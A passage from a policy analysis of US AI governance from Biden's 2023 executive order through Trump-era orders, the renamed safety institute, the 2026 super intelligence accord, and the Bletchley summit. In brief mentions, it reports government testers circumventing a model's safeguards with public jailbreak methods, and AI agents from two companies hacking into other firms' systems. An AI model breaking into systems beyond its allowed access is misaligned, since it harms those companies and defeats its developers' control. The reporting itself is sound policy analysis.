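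The ACLU's other criticism matters more for benefits. States run Medicaid (the health programme for people on low incomes), food assistance and unemployment insurance, largely with federal money. OMB encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when setting grant conditions, but did not require them to. A state could therefore run the same eligibility model as a federal agency without following any of the practices.

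### The December deadline

Agencies were using far more AI by the time the safeguards were due. FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, reported 710 uses in the previous year's inventory. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* gives more than 1,700 as of 16 December 2024, of which agencies had classed 227 as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both.

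OMB had granted extensions for 206 of those 227 uses, or 91 per cent. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, wrote of extensions in "select cases", which does not fit that figure. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) gives a more encouraging picture of what agencies had completed. They had done impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of the flagged uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 per cent. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing, contesting or opting out.

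Her figures are consistent with the extensions, because a system needed one if it lacked even one required practice. Agencies most often asked for extensions because they had not finished independent evaluations, impact assessments or work to reduce emerging risks. But more than half of the rights-impacting uses still gave people no right to contest a decision, which is the practice that helps someone a system has already wronged.

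The December count was also incomplete. By 23 January 2025, the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* had grown to 2,133 uses, including 351 that affected rights or safety. OMB's deadline made agencies identify such systems and justify delays, which no earlier rule had done. But when Biden left office, the requirement to comply or stop using them had not yet taken effect for most of the systems flagged in December.

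### Guidance on housing, employment and health care

Outside the government, the order's work on present harms consisted mainly of advice. The table lists the main documents.

| Area | Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Housing Department guidance on tenant screening and online advertising | May 2024 | None of its own; explains the Fair Housing Act |
| Employment | Labor Department bulletin on AI, working hours and pay | April 2024 | None of its own; explains existing labour law |
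| Employment | Labor Department guidance to federal contractors on AI in hiring | April 2024 | None of its own; explains contractors' existing duties |
| Employment | Labor Department best practices for employers and developers | October 2024 | Voluntary |
| Public benefits | Health and Agriculture Departments' advice to states on automated decisions | April 2024 | Advisory |
| Health care | Health Department rule on discrimination, under the Affordable Care Act | May 2024 | Binding on providers and insurers that receive federal health funding |

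The guidance could still make a difference, because a landlord who reads that the Fair Housing Act covers screening software has less excuse for ignoring the law, and a lawyer can cite the department's interpretation.

The health rule is the only document in the table that created a new duty. It requires providers and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care tools rely on characteristics such as race, sex or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The rule covers the kind of system that put Black patients at a disadvantage. The order deserves only limited credit for it, because the Health Department had proposed the rule in 2022 under a 2010 law, and the duty to check tools did not begin until May 2025.

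### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced an AI safety institute within NIST on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, which never mentions such an institute. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) describes the institute as a way to continue efforts that the order had begun. No statute protected the institute, so a new administration could change its purpose without congressional approval.

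The institute's initial work covered both agendas. Commerce said it would develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would help researchers study both emerging risks and known effects. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser who had worked on the order, became its director in February 2024. Paul Christiano joined in April as head of AI safety. He had led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

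On 29 August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on risks and ways to reduce them. The institute could share its findings with the companies but could not stop a release.

The US AI Safety Institute published two sets of test results with its British counterpart before Biden left office, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and the ability to write software and develop AI. The testers also tried to get around the safeguards in Anthropic's model, and the American team usually succeeded with publicly known methods. Neither set included a test for discrimination.

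Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 pushed the institute further in this direction by making it the government's main contact for voluntary model testing and asking it to examine at least two frontier models (the most capable available). The risks to look for included help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and malicious behaviour by a model acting on its own. The last of these was the closest anyone came to acting on the order's single phrase about evading human control.

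The institute's remit therefore covered both present and catastrophic risks, but its published model tests dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risks and the skills that might lead to them. This supports the critics' fear that an institution responsible for both will come to focus on catastrophic risks. A reasonable explanation, though, is that officials can ask a general model about pathogens before its release, but whether a lender discriminates depends on the lender's own system and customers.

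### The reporting rule and biological risk

The Commerce Department met its January 2024 deadline by using the Defense Production Act to require leading developers to answer a survey about their models and safety tests. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule to require such reporting.

Under the proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and on large computing clusters, including those planned for the following six months. The bureau kept the order's speed threshold for clusters but raised the network threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so fewer clusters would have qualified. It took public comments until October and had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. The separate proposal on cloud companies' foreign customers, open since January 2024, was not final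 either.

On biological risk, the White House science office published its framework for screening synthetic DNA orders in April 2024. Suppliers would check both the sequence and the customer. Recipients of federal research funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, but it did not bind suppliers directly, and privately funded laboratories could still buy from others. The purchasing requirement was due to start in April 2025, so it never applied while the order was in force.

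The Department of Homeland Security finished its report on AI and weapons of mass destruction in April 2024. The National Academies study of AI and biosecurity did not appear until March 2025. Both informed officials but did not require any company to act. Officials had written the binding measures on catastrophic risk, but most of these, like most of the safeguards in M-24-10, had not yet taken effect.

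### One list of twelve risks

NIST came closer than any other agency to putting both agendas in one tool. Its profile for generative AI, numbered AI 600-1 and published in July 2024, is a voluntary supplement to the general risk framework it had issued the year before. The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- information or capabilities for CBRN weapons;
- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods;
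- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- loss of data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias and homogenization, or overly uniform output;
- poor interaction between people and AI, such as over-reliance;
- damage to information integrity, including disinformation;
- damage to information security, including easier cyberattacks;
- infringement of intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual deepfakes;
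- weaknesses in the supply chain, such as badly vetted data or components.

The list puts weapons first only because it is alphabetical. If the 12 risks are classified by the danger each describes, one is catastrophic, nine are mainly present harms, and two (information integrity and information security) could be either.

NIST says it included only risks for which there was already empirical evidence, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This explains why loss of control is missing. NIST's quotation of the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also stops before the clause on dangerous abilities, which mentions evading human control.

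NIST's profile applied its standard of evidence more generously to weapons than to loss of control. The studies it cites found that language models of the time gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. The case for including weapons rested on possible future capabilities, particularly those of specialised tools for designing chemical or biological agents. For bias, by contrast, NIST could cite existing image generators that showed too few women and members of racial minorities when asked for pictures of doctors or judges.

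The profile suggests more than 200 actions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The actions are not designed to cover the twelve risks evenly. They mainly concern the only four subjects that the working group advising NIST considered: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and disclosure of incidents.

Provenance means recording where content came from and whether AI made or altered it. That helps against deepfakes and disinformation but does little about a chatbot that explains how to grow a pathogen or one that ranks job applicants unfairly. Testing and incident disclosure, two of the profile's four subjects, help with all of these problems, weapons as well as bias. Environmental impacts fit only under governance, the broadest subject, so the profile's emphasis favours some present harms over others.

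Counting the actions listed for each risk would not show how much weight each received, because one instruction to test a model before release can cover weapons, privacy and bias together. A developer could follow it for whichever of these it cares about most, and NIST could not require testing for any of them. The AI Safety Institute also issued separate draft guidance on preventing people from misusing dual-use models, so catastrophic risks were covered in a specialist document as well as on the shared list.

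### Completion and transparency

The White House said that agencies had met every deadline up to 180 days. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* looked for public evidence other than the White House's own fact sheets, and confirmed that 49 of the 69 requirements due by then (71 per cent) had been met. Another 11 were in progress, and for nine there was no conclusive evidence. At 90 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* had confirmed 11 of 21 (52 per cent).

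Stanford HAI found the administration more open than its predecessors had been about earlier orders on AI. It also found that few agencies gave clear and timely updates, and that the White House sometimes claimed activities that did not match any requirement. The confirmed totals do not separate work on present risks from work on catastrophic ones, and they would be a poor way to compare the two. Guidance on tenant screening has to be public to be useful, but companies' safety reports and weapons assessments may have to stay secret, so outsiders might be unable to verify completed work on catastrophic risks.

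In September 2024 Congress's auditors reached a more favourable result on a narrower question. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the requirements it examined, which were due by the end of March. The auditors chose tasks with clear products that affected management and hiring across the government, such as setting up a White House AI council and planning recruitment. None was specific to either the present-risk or the catastrophic-risk agenda. GAO counted some late work as fully implemented, including a framework due in January that arrived on 27 June.

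One of the 13 tasks required OMB to issue M-24-10. OMB did so in March 2024, but nine months later 206 systems needed extra time to comply with it. Most of the tasks that the Stanford team confirmed have the same gap between issuing a document and changing practice. The Labor Department, for example, completed its task by publishing best practices, regardless of whether employers read them.

### Money and staff

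Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the AI Safety Institute in fiscal year 2024, a small sum for an organisation meant to test the world's most advanced models. The order's work on present harms had no comparable single budget. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) gives the nearest figures, which concern the chief AI officers who had to enforce M-24-10.

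In their budget requests for fiscal year 2025, 65 per cent of agencies did not specifically ask for money for AI. Those that did requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's operations. If all 24 of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had asked for that amount, the total would have been about $6.5 million. The Defense Department proposed far more, $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, but that office does much more than manage risk.

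These figures are not a fair measure of the two agendas. The institute's $10 million was an appropriation, while the others were requests for a different year. Chief AI officers also had to promote the use of AI, and existing civil-rights staff did much of the work on discrimination, but nobody recorded their time on AI separately. The GAO reports that agencies requested $1.9 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2024, but neither that sum nor the order's recruitment drive can be divided neatly between present harms and catastrophic risks.

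Staffing figures are even scarcer, and neither the GAO audit nor the Stanford assessment compares how many people worked on each agenda. Of the 80 agencies that had publicly named a chief AI officer by October 2024, 89 per cent had chosen someone who already held another job, such as chief information officer. The institute, by contrast, could recruit specialists such as Christiano for its single purpose.

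Shortages did affect the work on present harms. Stanford HAI found that 28 of the 42 agencies that had filed compliance plans for M-24-10 described barriers to responsible use, most often a lack of resources, expertise or technical infrastructure. This fits Ryan Calo's point that money and attention are finite. It does not show that work on catastrophic risk caused the shortages, because the institute's whole budget, split among the 24 large agencies, would have given each only about $417,000.

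## What remained in US policy after the order was revoked

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He did so in Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda without giving a separate reason for the one on AI.

The revocation ended Biden's instructions to agencies, including those with deadlines still to come, but it did not cancel what agencies had already issued. Guidance and memoranda stay in effect until the office that wrote them withdraws them, and an agency generally has to propose repealing a regulation and take public comments before doing so. Trump therefore needed a second order to deal with the documents agencies had produced under Biden's order.

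### The review under Executive Order 14179

On 23 January Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14179. He told his White House advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Executive Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted with his new AI policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption from them in the meantime. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10, its memorandum on agencies' own use of AI, and a companion memorandum on buying AI.

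The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Testing whether models could help someone build a weapon plainly serves national security. A check for bias had to qualify as promoting human flourishing or competitiveness, and Trump made that harder by writing that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He defined neither phrase, so the reviewers could decide for themselves whether a fairness test was a safeguard or promoted a social agenda.

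### What happened to each part

The table shows what had become of the main parts of Biden's programme by November 2026.

| Part of the programme | Harm it addressed | What happened | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Catastrophic | Dropped | Voluntary government access to models with advanced cyber abilities |
| AI Safety Institute | Both in its remit, mainly catastrophic in its published tests | Renamed twice, with a narrower remit | A centre that tests models for national-security risks |
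| Rules for agencies' own AI (M-24-10) | Mainly present | Replaced with a shorter set | M-25-21, with one category, "high-impact AI" |
| Civil-rights guidance | Present | Lost White House support and part of its legal basis | The anti-discrimination statutes it explained |
| NIST's AI risk framework | Both | Kept, with a recommendation to delete some subjects | A voluntary framework |

The revocation ended the reporting duty, the order's strictest measure on catastrophic risk, along with the computing thresholds and the tasks on hiring and tenant screening. The Commerce Department had not finished its standing rule on reporting, so no regulation kept the duty in force.

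More of the rules for agencies' own use of AI survived. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which merges the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It keeps seven minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt them.

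Under M-25-21, an agency that uses a predictive model to decide who gets a disability payment must still test the model, assess its effects and let a rejected applicant appeal to a person. It no longer has a separate duty to compare the model's accuracy across demographic groups, or to offer applicants a human decision from the start. Officials therefore have less reason to check whether a model that works well on average works badly for one group.

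Some of M-24-10 lasted partly because it was based on two laws, and revoking Biden's order did not remove the obligations those laws placed on OMB. Stanford HAI lists one of them, the AI in Government Act, among the pillars of AI strategy in Trump's first term.

The civil-rights guidance had explained existing laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, that landlords, lenders and employers must still obey. Trump weakened the guidance through two other executive orders. On 21 January 2025, in Executive Order 14173, he revoked a 1965 order that barred federal contractors from discriminating by race or sex. The Labor Department's advice on AI in hiring had covered how contractors could comply with that order, among other rules. In April, in Executive Order 14281, he directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. This liability covers practices that look neutral but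 harm one group more than another, which is how automated systems often discriminate.

### The AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 also called for a plan to carry out the new policy. The White House published the U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in July under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan contains recommendations to agencies and places no duties on companies.

On weapons and cyberattacks, the White House kept much of Biden's approach. It recommended that the former AI Safety Institute lead tests of frontier models for national-security risks, working with developers and with agencies that know about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Like Biden's science office, it wanted recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also proposed research on interpreting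 and controlling AI systems, which is relevant to the risk of losing control of them.

The plan's best-known passage on present harms recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its risk framework. The revocation did not affect the framework, which NIST had published in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order. The proposed deletions correspond closely to information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, three of the twelve risks in NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, and none of the three concerns weapons. The framework is voluntary, so companies could still test for bias after the deletions, but they would have less official encouragement to do so.

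The plan still addresses some present harms, with measures to help workers and proposals for how courts could deal with deepfake evidence. Two months earlier, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Biden's order had offered only research and guidance on the same problem.

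### The renamed safety institute

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The institute's tasks changed less than his words implied. A few days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had described a draft announcement that kept "safety" in the name and left the institute's responsibilities largely the same.

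The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security. The tests focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also assesses foreign models for hidden flaws and foreign influence, and it represents US interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. The page does not list discrimination, fraud or privacy among the centre's tasks, and it does not name loss of control.

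NIST made the same change of emphasis in the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the group of outside organisations that had supported the institute, and dropped "Safety" from its name in May 2026. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes a new focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting AI technology developed in the United States.

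The centre still has a mandate, but it is weak. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, reports a budget of $10 million a year, the amount Congress allowed in 2024 and about one-eighth of what the British equivalent receives. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre also stopped publishing its assessments of how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. It still publishes some material, and NIST's website advertises CAISSI guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation.

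Officials have also moved control of the centre towards the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press they fear that political appointees could alter or suppress test results, while others said the move could bring the centre more influence and money.

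### State laws and algorithmic discrimination

Several states had passed their own AI laws by the end of 2025, and Trump addressed these on 11 December in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14365. He named only one, a Colorado act against "algorithmic discrimination", passed in 2024 to make developers and users of AI take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

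Trump wrote that the act "may even force AI models to produce false results" in order to avoid different effects on protected groups. This can happen when a lender must approve two groups at equal rates even though they really do differ in how often they default on loans, because the lender may have to depart from its best predictions. But correcting the health system that used past spending as a stand-in for need would make its judgements more accurate. The objection therefore applies to some methods of reducing disparities but not to the general aim of preventing discrimination.

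The order attacks such laws in several ways:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to alter truthful outputs.
- States on that list would lose certain federal broadband money, as far as the law allows, and agencies had to consider adding similar conditions to other grants.
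- The Federal Trade Commission had 90 days to explain when its own ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law that requires a model to alter truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

Under Section 8 of the order, the proposed bill must not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and officials may add other exceptions. The exception for state government use would protect a state's safeguards on its own benefits software, but not a law like Colorado's that also applies to private employers and lenders.

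These exceptions apply only to the proposed bill. The sections that give the Attorney General's task force and the Secretary of Commerce their powers contain no exceptions, so the task force could still sue over a state's child-safety law, and the Secretary could still list it.

Executive Order 14365 mainly threatens state laws on present harms, but it does not protect those on catastrophic risk. It also required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. States that require frontier developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents could lose those rules too.

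### Voluntary model testing in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model notably good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. OpenAI then announced a cyber model of its own. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that the two releases reshaped the administration's approach to AI, after months of internal dispute between officials worried about security and others opposed to regulation.

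Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models in May but cancelled the ceremony at short notice. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against it by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days to examine a model, and the final order gave it up to 30.

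*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, deals almost entirely with cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using these provisions to create any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The order also addresses a present harm by telling the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

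Biden's order would have required a developer that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations to disclose the training run, its security measures and its results on tests for biological and cyber abilities, but not to hand over the model. Under Trump's framework, the developer can decline to take part. If it does take part, officials can examine the model and may learn more than they would from the company's own test reports. The framework's designation depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the government may miss important models if major developers stay out or if officials define the category too narrowly.

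The larger difference between the two orders is that Trump's has no counterpart to Biden's sections on workers, civil rights and privacy. The Congressional Research Service overstates the contrast on safety when it describes a shift from "AI safety", such as encoding human values in AI systems, to "AI security", such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. Biden's section on safety was already mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure. The Trump administration has also used compulsion at least once, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

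### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

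Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted. The companies will monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that these controls work, and an independent board committee will receive the reports. The signatories left open whether these measures should become law "over time", and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

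The accord addresses catastrophic risks and a form of loss of control that has already caused harm on a smaller scale, but it contains no commitment on discrimination, privacy or workers. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to Biden in July 2023 are a fair comparison because they were equally unenforceable. In those, the companies promised to study harmful bias and protect privacy, as well as to test for biological and cyber risks. The accord therefore covers present harms less than the 2023 commitments did, even though signing it required very little of the companies.

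On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law permits. Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but in US government documents it now covers all AI, including software that screens tenants. The new term is therefore not evidence that officials have become more concerned about machines that surpass humans.

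On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It will coordinate policy and deal with companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Crowell & Moring, citing press reports, says the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the announcement that gives the force power to enforce the accord.

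The Force could still look at present harms, since the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has authority over fraud and consumer protection. *The Task Force Is Real* (White Rabbit Report, 2026) also lists civil liberties among the subjects in the Force's charter, but this is weak evidence because the newsletter relays Politico's account of the document.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a mandate to act against misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. The new task force also takes over the work of the one the Attorney General set up in January to challenge state AI laws. The same officials will therefore coordinate prosecutions of one present harm, AI fraud, and lawsuits that could strike down state protections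 against another, algorithmic discrimination.

### Why some measures survived

One explanation for this record is that the security agenda was better placed to survive a change of government. It fitted Trump's stated policy, and voluntary testing had support from industry and both parties in Congress. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie attributed the survival of the institute's core mission to bipartisan support. He was writing for an advocacy group that wanted the mission to continue, but the institute's list of tasks supports his account. When Mythos alarmed officials in 2026, the government already had people who knew how to test such models.

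The reporting duty does not fit this explanation well, because it served national security at least as directly as the institute did. Trump kept the security measures that relied on companies' consent but dropped the reporting duty, which compelled them to hand over information. US policy still covered catastrophic risk but had lost its strongest means of dealing with it.

There is good evidence for the other explanation, that the new administration would have removed civil-rights measures from any document. Trump also revoked Biden's orders on racial equity on 20 January and the 1965 order on contractors the next day, although none of these had anything to do with AI catastrophes. Colorado's law dealt only with discrimination, and it was the one state law he singled out for attack. Civil-rights measures that stood alone fared no better, which suggests that combining them with catastrophic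 risk did not cause the losses.

Trump supported some measures on present harms. He signed a law against sexual deepfakes, told officials drafting a bill to override state AI laws to exempt child-safety laws, and kept an appeals process for people affected by federal agencies' use of AI. He objected to rules about group disparities and to regulation that he thought would slow the industry, and neither objection followed the division between present and catastrophic harms.

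Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration now treats model safety as a national-security matter, which overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. This resembles the distraction argument, though he blames national-security language rather than talk of extinction. The accord supports his account of officials' focus in late 2026. That focus cannot explain the earlier losses, because Trump had revoked Biden's order and ended the contractors' duties more than a year before Mythos made frontier models an urgent subject at the White House.

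## The AI summits and the UK institute, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The change in American priorities was also visible abroad. Governments have held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each ended with a non-binding declaration. At Bletchley the governments warned of catastrophic harm from AI and called for fairness, privacy and the protection of human rights, but in New Delhi they did neither.

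### The Bletchley Declaration

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit to discuss frontier AI. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) justified the summit on the grounds that companies might soon release models many times more powerful than existing ones, that even the developers found the abilities of such models hard to predict, and that people with bad intentions could get hold of them. The government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists five objectives. Four concern the risks of frontier AI or research and cooperation on its safety, and the fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good. None mentions the harm that existing systems were doing.

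Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the declaration on the first day, and New Zealand joined a year later. It covers more than the objectives did. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) notes that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. It lists issues that need attention, including the protection of human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation and privacy. It calls all of them "critically important" and affirms "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

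The next paragraph turns to "particular safety risks" at the frontier, including deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments are most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and write that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They say that understanding these risks better is "especially urgent", which is slightly stronger than their wording on bias and privacy.

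The Bletchley Declaration discusses present and catastrophic risks together in its opening paragraphs but sets an agenda only for frontier risk. The governments welcome other international bodies' work on rights and fairness, and take on no task on discrimination themselves. On frontier risk, they plan to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, develop policies that include safety tests and better expertise within governments, support a research network on frontier AI safety, and meet again in 2024.

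This division was defensible because other forums were already working on present harms, while no equivalent body dealt with frontier models. The Council of Europe, for example, was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, which the UK and others welcomed at the summit. The US government had a similar excuse for giving companies new duties only on catastrophic risk, since existing laws covered discrimination. But the governments at Bletchley gave those other forums no money, deadline or request, so the declaration did nothing for them beyond expressing approval.

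### The civil-society letter and the government's answer

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes the letter at length. He worked for Connected by Data, a British campaign group that coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions.

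They objected to both the guest list and the subject. They wrote that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the summit gave too much time to distant, speculative dangers from frontier AI, whose developers were themselves trying to influence regulation. Their own examples were people fired by an algorithm, people profiled by lenders according to identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale".

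In their appeal to Sunak, the signatories argued that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. Their position was close to that of safety researchers who want governments to address both, but the signatories would have started with present harms rather than future risks.

Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had announced earlier in October that only 100 people could come because the venue was small, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. The venue's size does not explain why particular people were invited. The official summary puts attendance at about 150, including some people from civil society.

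Sunak had defended the subject in a speech on 26 October. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* quotes him as saying that extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that its consequences would be so serious that governments had to consider it. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate a technology that nobody yet fully understood. Britain had instead put £100 million into a new taskforce to evaluate models, which he said was more than any other country was spending on AI safety.

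The UK government came closest to answering the letter's main complaint three days later, when its 2 November summary of the summit gave a version of the "address both" reply. According to the summary, participants disagreed about which risks should come first but noted that work on frontier risks "is not mutually exclusive from addressing existing AI risks and harms". They wanted governments to tackle present harms "with the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency".

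Alongside it, several countries and companies agreed that governments would help test new models before release, and all the countries welcomed a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Participants also discussed eight more ambitious ideas for later summits. Six concerned how to test, regulate or release powerful models, for instance by requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before deploying it. Another concerned the use of AI to interfere with elections, and the last was a general wish that everyone share in AI's benefits and be safe from its harms.

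Present concerns also received money. The UK, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for AI development work in Africa, not far short of Sunak's £100 million for the taskforce. But the African programme was meant to spread the benefits of AI and make its use more responsible, and would not have helped a British worker dismissed by an algorithm.

### Kamala Harris in London

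The most prominent politician to take up the critics' case was US Vice-President Kamala Harris, who spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) starts with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. Harris says people call these threats existential because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She calls them profound and says they demand global action.

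She then turns to harms already happening that, "to many people, also feel existential". She describes an elderly man thrown off his healthcare plan by a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father imprisoned because a biased facial recognition system wrongly identified him. She asks whether each case is not existential for the person or their family. She also says a flood of false information is existential for democracy.

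Harris uses "existential" both for threats to the survival of the species and for threats that ruin one person's life. A threat of the second kind can be far smaller than one of the first, so her argument does not settle Ryan Calo's question of which danger a government with limited money should deal with first. It is better as an argument about what counts as AI safety. She proposes that the term should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

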